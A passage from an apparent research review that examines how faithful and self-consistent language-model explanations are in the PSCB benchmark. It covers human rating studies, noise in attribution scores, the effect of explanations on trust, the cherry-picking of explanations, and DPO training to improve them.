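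More importantly, the guarantee applies to the words that people marked, which may differ from the words that influenced the model. If a model answered a question about a knee injury correctly because of an irrelevant word, an explanation that listed "knee" and "twisting" could match the marked words exactly and still be unfaithful. Li and Huai's method therefore limits how far explanations depart from human judgement, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

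## Whether people judge the better-scored explanations to be better

Admoni and colleagues argue that the wide spread of Spearman scores in PSCB reflects meaningful differences in explanation quality. If they are right, people who see the best- and worst-scored explanations of an answer side by side should usually prefer the best-scored one, or at least learn more from it. Nobody seems to have run that comparison. The closest evidence comes from studies where people rated several explanations of the same item, and studies of what makes people rate an explanation highly.

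### The examples and the rating study in PSCB

Admoni and colleagues support their claim with example heatmaps from ECQA, including the one about sails, in which the best-scored explanation also tends to make more sense to a reader. But a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens. Even if the scores were unrelated to quality, the more sensible of the two explanations would score higher for about half of the questions, leaving thousands of good examples to choose from.

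They also ran a small study with human raters, but for a different purpose. They had trained versions of the models to write explanations with higher scores, and wanted to check that the training hadn't made the explanations worse to read. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations, half from the trained models and half from the original ones. The students saw the explanations one at a time, each with the model's answer, and rated their plausibility from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

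The students never compared a best explanation with a worst one, and the averages are too high for the ratings to show much difference between them. With an average of 2.92, at least 92 percent of the ratings must have been 3s. If half of the explanations from the original models had been best-scored and half worst-scored, and every rating below 3 had gone to the worst-scored ones, the two halves would still have averaged 3.00 and 2.84. This is called a ceiling effect, where almost everything gets the top rating, so the ratings can't show which explanations are better.

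The instructions may have raised the ratings. They told the students to ignore other possible answers, outside knowledge and the model's internal reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a model chose "Mexico" in a question about Colorado, and its explanation wrongly mentioned a border with Chihuahua, a Mexican state. A rater who followed the instructions would not mark the explanation down for this error, even if they knew the geography.

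Admoni and colleagues didn't ask the students to judge self-consistency, because they hold that people can't see it. A reader can't tell how heavily an explanation depends on the word "sails". This is a good reason not to measure self-consistency with human ratings, which Jacovi and Goldberg similarly ruled out as a measure of faithfulness.

People can't see an explanation's score, but researchers can still check whether people rate better-scored explanations higher. Similarly, a study can test whether people with high blood pressure feel worse, even though they can't see their own blood pressure. The examples are convincing only because readers can see that one explanation is better, so the claim about quality needs this kind of check. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether more self-consistent explanations are more helpful to users.

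### Ratings of several explanations for the same question

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, collected ratings of several explanations per question, though for a much older model, the GPT-3 of mid-2021. They used 250 questions from CommonsenseQA, the dataset for which ECQA provides human-written explanations, and 250 items from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each item. For the default explanation, it always took the most likely next token, and the other four were random samples. Three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation was acceptable. The table shows how often all three accepted an explanation.

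| Accepted by all three raters | CommonsenseQA | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Default explanation | 46.3% | 31.5% |
| Sampled explanations | 25.1% | 11.3% |
| At least one of the five | 79.5% | 51.2% |

Chance can make explanations of the same question seem to differ greatly in quality, as they do in the last row, just as it can produce a best-worst gap. Suppose all the explanations were equally good, and each crowdworker had a 63 percent chance of accepting any of them. All three crowdworkers would then accept a given explanation 25 percent of the time, but there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one of five explanations was accepted by all three.

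In that imaginary case, the raters would agree only as often as expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha would be 0. The actual values were 0.34 for CommonsenseQA and 0.39 for the sentence pairs. The raters often disagreed, but some explanations really were more acceptable than others.

A further experiment shows that this was true even among explanations of the same question. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a language model on the raters' judgements and used it as a filter to choose one of the five explanations. All three raters had accepted the filter's choice for 60 percent of the CommonsenseQA test questions, compared with 31 percent for a random choice. The filter couldn't have predicted random errors by the raters, so it must have detected real differences between the explanations.

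However, much of its advantage came from avoiding the random samples. Choosing the explanation to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability, nearly always the default one, already achieved 52 percent. All five explanations in PSCB are random samples, so there is no default explanation to choose.

GPT-3 also received the correct answer with each question, so it was explaining that answer, which wasn't necessarily its own. It could explain answers it hadn't chosen just as well as those it had. A reader therefore can't tell from a good explanation whether the model arrived at the answer that way.

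The acceptance rates are now mainly of historical interest because newer models write much better, and the near-perfect plausibility ratings in PSCB suggest that people would now accept most explanations. The harder question is whether people can tell which of two acceptable explanations is better.

In a newer study, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a single annotator judged 1,581 explanations that Llama 3 had written for 100 sentence pairs, about 16 per pair. The prompts asked the model to list every possible explanation for each of three labels, so these weren't repeated samples. The annotator preferred explanations that gave relevant information in support of a reasonable label.

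Chen and colleagues then replaced some human-written explanations with either preferred or unpreferred ones, and tested how well the model predicted how 100 people had divided their votes among the three labels. The unpreferred explanations did slightly better on most measures. On one measure, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored about 0.75 to 0.76, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 for the preferred ones.

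Chen and colleagues suggest that the explanations that weren't preferred were more varied, which could help when trying to predict disagreement. The differences are small, and one person's preferences are weak evidence. Still, the explanations people prefer may not be the most useful for a given purpose.

### What the ratings depend on

Readers can also prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to the words it is based on. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people rate explanations of film recommendations. A language model wrote the explanations using five prompts, and the study included 20 from each. Longer explanations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.458 between word count and rating, and so did explanations that were harder to read.

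The shortest explanations, at about 28 words on average, had the lowest average rating, 3.12 out of 5, but people may have disliked them for reasons other than length. They came from a prompt that gave the model only the chain of facts behind the recommendation, such as a film the user had watched and its genre.

The explanations with the highest average rating, 3.63, came from a prompt that contained nothing about the user's tastes or how the system had chosen the film. The model made up plausible reasons, and participants rated them higher than the real ones. The participants were judging recommendations meant for someone else, which made invented details hard to notice.

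People also agreed little with each other. About 17 people rated each explanation, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the prompt. When Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 language models rate the same explanations, the ratings varied less. In one group of explanations, the standard deviation was 1.26 points among people and 0.55 among models. The models also favoured longer explanations, with a correlation of 0.506 between length and rating. Replacing human raters with models would therefore hide some of the disagreement between readers without removing the preference for length.

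The crowdworkers who rated GPT-3's explanations also responded to style. Their judgements of whether an explanation was acceptable correlated at 0.31 with its grammar, 0.22 with how well it supported the answer and only 0.05 with whether it added new information. A filter given the explanations but not the question picked an acceptable one 47 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a random choice.

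Preferences like these could create a link between ratings and Spearman scores, or hide one. If longer explanations had higher Spearman scores, people might prefer the best-scored explanations only because they were longer. If longer explanations had lower scores, a preference for length could cancel out a real preference for self-consistency.

The scores may depend on parts of the text that readers ignore. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared words that people highlighted, words that models named as important and the results of attribution methods. In English film reviews, people and most models agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the attribution methods tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens.

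Brandl and Eberle used gradient-based methods, so LIME may behave differently. But PSCB's main experiments kept punctuation, so some differences in Spearman scores could come from tokens that no reader would consider important.

### Testing usefulness instead of preference

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers, as it should if it shows what the model relies on.

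*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes such a test with 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received another model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation, and predicted that model's answer to the second. Because the predictor was a language model, the results don't show how much people would learn from the explanations. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across three models.

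| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation by the model | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |

A stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence helped much more than a fluent rewrite of the attributions, so an explanation that reads better isn't necessarily more useful.

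The large gains from step-by-step reasoning are partly misleading, because most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama. One question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact would help predict the response of almost any competent model. Hong and Roth found that Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and 18 points on average when it predicted those of the other models.

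*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also used language models as predictors. The explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so explanations can contain information about how a model will behave.

Neither result shows whether the best-scored of five explanations is more useful than the worst. Hong and Roth used only one explanation per answer. Post-hoc explanations added just 3 or 4 points on average, so a difference between the best and the worst could be hard to detect without many questions.

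### How much people's own explanations vary

People also disagree about which words matter, and their disagreement is a baseline for judging the variation in models. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, asked 42 readers to classify ten excerpts from French-language articles as news or opinion. The readers highlighted the words behind each decision, using three colours to rank their importance. The researchers also trained 100 copies of a classifier on the same articles, changing only the random seed, and computed attributions for each copy.

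The variation in the attributions is therefore between trained models, not between samples from one model. None of it is estimator noise, because the attribution method has no random steps.

To measure agreement, Bogaert and colleagues correlated each reader's highlights with the average of the other readers' highlights, and did the same for the classifiers. Across all words, the classifiers agreed more than the readers did. Their average correlations were about 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. When the researchers kept only the most important word in each explanation, agreement fell for both groups, but it fell so much more for the classifiers that the readers now agreed more.

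Readers and classifiers also gave weight to different kinds of words. In one news article, the readers mostly highlighted sources, dates and figures, while the classifiers gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "comments". In one opinion piece, the readers highlighted loaded verbs such as "mock", while the classifiers gave more weight to connecting words such as "however".

Part of the difference in agreement came from the scoring format. Rounding the classifiers' attribution scores to the four levels available to readers (three colours or no highlight) made the two groups more alike. Bogaert and colleagues caution that rounding can raise correlations by itself.

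People's explanations vary too, so it is unreasonable to expect a model's explanations to match perfectly. But the five explanations in PSCB are all about one answer from one model, so a closer comparison would be one person explaining the same decision several times, rather than 42 readers who may each have a different reason for it.

### A study that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to show people the best- and worst-scored explanations of the same answer and ask which is better, without revealing the scores.

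The researchers would first need to repeat the attributions, because with a single run, many explanations would rank best by luck. In the earlier example with 9 points of noise, the best and worst explanations are 27 points apart after one LIME run, but on average only about 10 of those points are real. In roughly one pair in nine, the explanation with the worst score is actually the better one. Averaging the scores over five runs would raise the average real difference to about 14 points and reduce the share of wrongly ordered pairs to about one in fifty. The noise check suggested earlier, with 200 questions and five rounds, would already provide these scores.

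If people preferred the better-scored explanation 60 percent of the time, a study with about 200 pairs, each from a different question, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference, even with one rater per pair. Detecting a 55 percent preference would take almost 800 pairs. With only one LIME run, some pairs would be ranked in the wrong order, which would reduce a 60 percent preference to about 58 percent and raise the number of pairs needed to more than 300.

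The two explanations should support the same option and be similar in length. Raters should see them in random order and be able to choose a tie or reject both, as in *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a study of explanations of misogynistic messages. Its two raters were experts and didn't know which system had written which explanation, but their agreement on preferences was only 0.333 for English and 0.286 for Italian. Both had also co-written the paper. A new study should use several independent raters per pair, and it would need more pairs if many ratings were ties.

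Since LIME and Integrated Gradients agree on the best explanation only about as often as they would by chance, the researchers should select some pairs with each method. If people preferred only the explanations that LIME scored highest, this would be evidence for LIME's version of the score and not for self-consistency in general.

A second group could take a usefulness test like Hong and Roth's, with people making the predictions. Each person would see a question, the model's answer and either the best-scored or the worst-scored explanation, and then predict the model's answer to a slightly changed question. The model's answers can vary between runs, which Herrewijnen and colleagues raise as a problem for tests of faithfulness, so the researchers should run each changed question several times and use the most common answer.

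The study would directly support Admoni and colleagues' claim only if readers clearly preferred the best-scored explanations, made better predictions after reading them, or both. If they made better predictions but had no preference, the score would be measuring something useful that readers don't recognise. If the study found neither, the score might still give some information about faithfulness, but there would be little reason to describe the best-worst gap as a difference in quality for readers.

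## What the gap means for someone who reads one explanation

Outside a study, people usually ask a model to explain an answer only once, so they see one random draw from the many explanations it could have generated. Without attribution scores, they can't tell whether that explanation is closer to the best or the worst of these. The style of the text is little help, since the students who rated explanations in the PSCB study found almost all of them plausible.

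An explanation also makes people less likely to ask a follow-up question that might produce a different explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers to hard yes-or-no questions from a fictional AI system called Theta. When Theta answered correctly, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71 percent of the time if it gave only the answer, and 28 percent of the time if it added an explanation. For wrong answers, the figures were 65 and 28 percent.

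### What an average says about one explanation

A published average doesn't solve this problem, because the scores vary so much around it. For the 8B model on ECQA, the average Spearman score with LIME was 18.5, and the estimated standard deviation among explanations of the same answer was 11.5. Suppose we call any score below 10 poor. (The threshold is arbitrary.) For a question with average scores, the threshold is

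(10 − 18.5) / 11.5 = −0.74

standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, 23 percent of values are lower than that. Nearly one reader in four would therefore get a poor explanation, even though the average is almost twice the threshold. About 5 percent would get a score below zero, and 16 percent would get one above 30.

Some questions have higher average scores than others, but this has little effect on a reader's chance of getting a poor explanation. If the published margins of error are standard errors, the true averages of different questions have a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Accounting for these differences raises the chance of a poor explanation from 23 to 25 percent. About four fifths of the variance in a single score comes from differences between explanations of the same question, and one fifth from differences between questions, so a reader who knew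 the average for a question would still know little about the one explanation they read.

Part of the spread is probably estimator noise, which affects the score but not the explanation. In the earlier example with 9 points of noise, the real standard deviation was 7.2 points, so the chance of a poor explanation would be about 12 percent. The threshold also depends on the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients, the same model's scores averaged 41.7 with a standard deviation of roughly 6.6, so almost none would be below 10.

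Readers might notice a bad explanation if they could compare it with others. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting headline suggestions from an AI assistant. The responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 11 styles, two of which included a deliberately false explanation. When people rated each response separately, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between styles. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower.

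Ranking forces people to choose, so it can reveal preferences too weak to matter in practice. A model told to write a false explanation may also produce one that is easier to spot than an ordinary error. Still, people who saw one response at a time gave no sign of noticing the false explanations.

### When someone else picks the explanation

So far, the reader has been seeing an explanation chosen at random. But in a demonstration or an audit, someone may have generated several explanations and kept the best. With the same average and standard deviation as before, the best of five would score about 32 and the best of 20 about 40. A single explanation has a 16 percent chance of scoring above 30, but the best of ten has an 82 percent chance. A company could therefore present a high score without changing the model.

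The best score is also partly luck. With 9 points of noise, the highest of five scores would fall from about 32 to about 24 on average if someone reran LIME on the same text and answer.

Someone can pick a convenient explanation without computing attribution scores. Suppose a bank uses a language model to help decide on loans, and nine out of ten explanations of one rejection mention the applicant's postcode. An employee who would rather not send the applicant one of those can keep regenerating until an explanation leaves the postcode out. This would take ten attempts on average, and each attempt takes seconds. The bank could then truthfully state that the model wrote the explanation. If only one explanation in ten mentioned the postcode, someone who wanted to embarrass the bank could regenerate until they got one that did.

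An auditor who samples explanations independently is more likely to find such cases, but may need many samples. If one explanation in ten mentions the postcode, five explanations will all omit it 59 percent of the time. The auditor would need 29 explanations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mention. If ten explanations contain no mention, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in four.

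Even a complete count would only show how often the postcode appears in the model's explanations. To find out whether it affected the decision, the auditor should change the postcode and run the model again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. At a minimum, anyone who publishes an explanation as evidence should give the number of explanations they generated, the rule for choosing the one they published and the spread of the scores. For example, a report could state that the researchers sampled ten explanations at temperature 0.7, printed the first, and found that the ten scores averaged 18 with a standard deviation of 11. "We show a representative example" isn't enough, because readers can't check what the writer considered representative.

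Researchers should decide how to choose which explanation to print before anyone reads the explanations. Printing the first one is a simple rule that leaves no room for preference, as long as the researchers don't start again when they dislike it. They should also count attempts with other prompts, and any explanations they excluded because the text was cut off or supported a different answer. Publishing all the explanations in an appendix would let readers check the choice.

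### Explanations and trust in wrong answers

All this would matter less if explanations had little effect on trust. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, they had a clear effect. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67 to 78 percent and agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. (Wrong answers did well because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

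In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from a very difficult Indian entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different material along with the answers.

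| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Full step-by-step reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

People rated post-hoc explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when given these explanations. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for R1's answers, so the ratings can't reflect any special insight into how R1 worked.

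The evidence that explanations increased trust in wrong answers is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The increase was 3.8 points, from 54.2 to 58.0 percent, and with about 100 judgements per group, even a 7-point difference could easily arise by chance. Trust in correct answers increased by 13.6 points, so people with post-hoc explanations judged slightly more answers correctly overall than people with none.

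Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanations, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent in the group that saw post-hoc explanations. Palod and colleagues suggest that people in the first group knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. But the other groups came from the same population, so the explanations may have helped a little.

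The explanations helped less with problems that people said they couldn't solve. On those problems, people given post-hoc explanations judged 51 percent of the answers correctly, which is about chance. People given arguments for and against an answer judged 57 percent correctly, and they also accepted the fewest wrong answers overall. Two-sided explanations are therefore promising, although the groups were small.

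*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations of electricity forecasts raised confidence but not accuracy. The study does not show whether the same happens when people read a language model's explanation of its own answer. All 2,730 judgements came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people, and the same two models wrote the explanations. The explanations described the SHAP values (Shapley values for each input) of a separate forecasting model.

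In one of the five tasks, the models had to guess whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7 percent of the time when they saw the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2 percent when they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5 when they were given the data, and to 3.92 when the explanation was added. The second rise wasn't statistically significant.

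This task was a poor test of whether an explanation can help. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had medium errors, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have been right 48 percent of the time, more often than the models were under any condition. Accuracy did not improve on any of the other four tasks either, and explanations seemed to make the models worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. Whether people would react the same way is unknown.

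### What happens when people see the inconsistency

If a single polished explanation can hide how much the model varies, showing people the variation might help. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this by accident. Three of the 12 explanations they had prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it didn't.

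The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. A follow-up experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) varied consistency deliberately, and people again relied less on inconsistent responses.

Relying less is an improvement only if people mainly stop relying on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues couldn't test this because none of the explanations for correct answers in their experiment contradicted themselves. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) had tested it earlier, in *One vs. Many*. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-generated passages, each giving either the correct answer, the United Kingdom, or a wrong one, Germany.

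The table combines Lee and colleagues' counts to show how many people switched to the AI's answer. It covers people whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of the passages. The top row includes people who saw only one passage.

| Passages | AI's answer correct | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No disagreement | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

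Disagreement between the AI's outputs made people less willing to follow it, but by almost the same amount whether it was right or wrong. When the outputs agreed, nearly everyone followed the AI, even when it was wrong. So if a model repeats the same mistake every time, showing several outputs could make people more likely to accept it.

Disagreement between two passages helped people answer questions about what they had read, and some participants wrote that it made them stop and think. There was no such benefit with three passages.

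In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) found that people could use variation more selectively. They asked 15 participants to point out unreliable claims in image descriptions. The participants were blind or had very limited vision, so they couldn't check a description against the image. Some descriptions came alone, some in a list of nine from three models, and some as a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed.

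Participants reported an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. Their rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with a single description to 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the summary. Most of the additional reports were justified. Among the claims that the researchers could classify as rightly or wrongly reported, 22 percent were false alarms with one description, 20 percent with the list and 13 percent with the summary.

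The researchers chose images that were likely to produce disagreement, so the benefit would probably be smaller for ordinary images. Participants who had several descriptions also relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between them, so they would usually miss an error that all three models shared.

The outputs in these studies contained conflicting facts, whereas the explanations in PSCB all concern the same answer. Much of their variation may be invisible to a reader, because two explanations can make nearly the same points while depending on different words in the question. A reader who compared them would see no reason for concern. In preliminary work, Lee and colleagues identified a closer match to PSCB's explanations, pairs of responses with the same answer but different supporting details, but they didn't test how people react to those pairs.

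### Different explanations can all be partly right

Explanations that differ may all be true. If someone asks why a car crashed, "the road was icy" and "the driver was going too fast" can both be correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people can explain the same decision in several valid ways, especially when the task is subjective, and consider it a mistake to treat one human explanation as the standard. They also see variation as an advantage when language models provide arguments for a person to weigh, because different explanations can include different considerations.

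A low cosine similarity between an explanation and the answer can mean that the explanation left something out, not that it was false. In the earlier three-word example, the answer "windy" had attribution scores of 2 for "sails", 3 for "windy" and 1 for "sea". If one explanation rests only on "sails" and another only on "windy", their similarities with the answer are 0.53 and 0.80. Combining their vectors with equal weight raises the similarity to 0.94, because together the two explanations cover most of what mattered.

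The researchers could test the defence on PSCB by combining the attribution vectors of the five explanations. If the explanations cover different parts of the reason, the combined vector should match the answer much better than any single one does. But combining vectors also averages out estimator noise, which would raise the score too, so the researchers would first need to measure that noise by repeating the LIME runs.

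Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes a broader case for using sets of explanations. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a formula with four features, trained five kinds of model on them, and calculated SHAP values. All five models were accurate and ranked recent credit inquiries first, but two ranked missed payments above the share of available credit in use and three ranked them below it. Li argues that with limited data, we can't tell which of several equally accurate accounts is the true one.

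Li also proves that an explanation simpler than the truth can look fine on average and still fail when circumstances change. Suppose its average error is within 0.02 of the true rule's, but for self-employed applicants its error is 0.4 higher. If a bank's new applicants are a mixture of 70 percent from the old population and 30 percent self-employed, the explanation's average error will exceed the true rule's by at least

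0.3 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.10

A set of explanations with different weaknesses may be more reliable than any single one. Li's method builds such a set to make predictions, and it was more accurate than the methods it was compared with.

However, Li's explanations describe patterns in data, and the different SHAP values came from different models. PSCB's explanations are about what produced one answer from one model. Many such explanations can be partly true, but not every plausible one is. If one explanation is that the postcode decided the loan application and another is that it played no part, at least one is wrong.

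Partly true explanations can also mislead. If both income and postcode led to a rejection, an explanation that mentions only income is accurate but incomplete, and the applicant may spend a year earning more only to be rejected again. Variation alone doesn't show that any explanation is false, but someone who has read only one shouldn't assume that it gives the whole reason or that what it omits is unimportant.

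## Choosing a better explanation or training for one

Software can sample several explanations, score them and show the reader the best one rather than a random one. Developers can also train the model so that its explanations usually score higher.

### Showing the best-scored explanation

Selecting among explanations leaves the model unchanged but takes a lot of computation. With five explanations and PSCB's settings, each question requires six LIME runs, or 3,000 scored texts. That may be acceptable for an audit of a few hundred answers, but it is too slow for most chatbots.

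The best-scored explanation is also usually worse than its score suggests, because part of its lead is luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its real lead over the mean is on average

real lead = measured lead × real variance / total variance

In the earlier example with 9 points of noise, 39 percent of the variance among the scores came from real differences. The best of five explanations in PSCB has a measured lead of about 13 points. If the same 39 percent applied, about 5 of those points would be real. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

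A larger budget allows either more explanations or repeated LIME runs on the same ones. The table compares these options, again assuming 9 points of noise.

| Explanations | Runs per text | Total LIME runs | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| 29 | 1 | 30 | 23 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 7 |

For the same 30 runs, sampling 29 explanations gives a better winner than measuring five explanations five times each. But the winner's score is much more inflated, so anyone publishing the score should measure the winner again. With 11 points of noise, the winner's real lead would be only about 2 points under either option.

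All of these leads are in LIME scores. LIME and Integrated Gradients agree on the best explanation no more often than chance, so the explanation with the best LIME score is probably about average by Integrated Gradients.

### Explanations that the model can test

Selection works better when we can directly test whether an explanation is correct, as we can with counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that leads the model to a different output. For the question about sails, the model might replace "sails" with "oars". If it then no longer chooses "windy", the word "sails" made a difference.

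Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked three small models to classify texts and then to rewrite each text so that its classification would change, altering as few words as possible. In one example, Llama 3 8B classified a film review as negative, then replaced "Alas, these are only hints" with "And indeed, these are more than just hints". The researchers checked such rewrites by having the model classify them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) recommends doing this kind of check in a new chat session, because a model may give the opposite result only because the request for it is still in its context.

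For film reviews, 94 to 95 percent of the rewrites by the two larger models changed the classification, compared with 39 percent for the smallest. The models did much worse on food recalls, which they had to sort into six types of hazard, with success rates between 11 and 41 percent. Llama often replaced one hazard with another of the same type, such as salmonella with E. coli. Google's Gemma models tended to only put the important word in bold.

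A later paper, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), solved this problem by sampling many rewrites at a high temperature and keeping those that passed the check. It also gives a formula for estimating how many tries the model needs. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP.

A simple calculation shows why repeated tries help. If each try has the same independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is

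1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Llama's rate of 29 percent on food recalls, nine independent tries would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, some texts are harder than others, and a model may repeat the same mistake. Variation between samples is an advantage here, and a high temperature increases it.

This method mostly avoids the problem of the winner's inflated score, because the software accepts any rewrite that passes the check and doesn't have to rank noisy scores. Luck matters only if the model's classification varies between runs, which repeating the check would reveal.

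But a rewrite can also pass by changing far too much. Among the rewritten film reviews that passed, Gemma 2B's had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.53, compared with 0.85 for Llama's, where 1 means identical. Even a small change that passes shows only what would have changed the output, not how the model used the words that were changed, so it can't replace an explanation in prose.

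### Training on the best and worst explanations

Admoni and colleagues used PSCB to train models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of texts written for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the model to make the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one. For every question, they chose the explanation with the highest Spearman score and rejected the one with the lowest. In the example about sails, the model would learn to prefer the explanation about wind to the one about calm seas.

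For each pair, standard DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (G_chosen − G_rejected))

G is how much the log-probability of a text has risen since training began, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the chosen explanation's log-probability has risen by 0.2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 0.3, a difference of 0.5. With β at 5.13, the value used for the 8B model on ECQA, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.07, so this pair has little further effect on the model. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the loss would still be 0.67.

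A high β therefore keeps the trained model close to the original. This protects its other abilities but may also limit how much its explanations can improve. Noise also limits the improvement because it puts some pairs in the wrong order. In the example with 9 points of noise, a model that perfectly imitated the chosen explanations would average about 23 on ECQA, although the measured scores of those explanations averaged about 32.

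### How much the scores improved

The table shows the 8B model's Spearman scores with LIME on ECQA questions that weren't used in training. After training, the new model wrote both the answers and the explanations.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of five | 5.00 | 7.86 | +2.86 |
| Mean | 18.22 | 20.58 | +2.36 |
| Best of five | 31.30 | 33.45 | +2.15 |
| Best-worst gap | 26.30 | 25.59 | −0.71 |

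Training raised all three scores by similar amounts, 2 to 3 points, and the gap between the best and worst barely narrowed. Admoni and colleagues conclude that training helps the weakest explanations most, but they emphasise the worst score's relative rise of 57 percent rather than its rise in points.

If the published margins of error are standard errors, the rise in the mean is about seven times its standard error, so it isn't due to chance in the choice of test questions. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of explanations that score below 10 would fall from about 23 to 17 percent, which would make some difference to readers.

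Percentages are especially misleading for scores near or below zero. On ARC-Easy, the 8B model's worst score rose by 3.66 points, from −1.90 to 1.76. The paper reports this as a 92.6 percent gain that nearly doubled the score, but 92.6 percent is 1.76 divided by 1.90, and doubling −1.90 would give −3.80.

When the trained model writes both the answers and the explanations, the mean score can also rise because the answers' attribution vectors changed. Admoni and colleagues therefore had the trained model explain the original model's answers as well. The table compares the mean Spearman scores with LIME.

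| Model and dataset | Original model | Only explanations from trained model | Answers and explanations from trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA | 18.22 | 20.22 | 20.58 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | 12.01 | 15.01 | 14.88 |
| 3B, ECQA | 22.52 | 22.65 | 24.71 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | 20.72 | 21.53 | 23.16 |

When the original model supplied the answers, nearly all of the gain remained for the 8B model, but almost none did for the 3B model on ECQA. The middle column of scores is the relevant one for improving the explanations of a model already in use, because replacing its answers as well means replacing the model.

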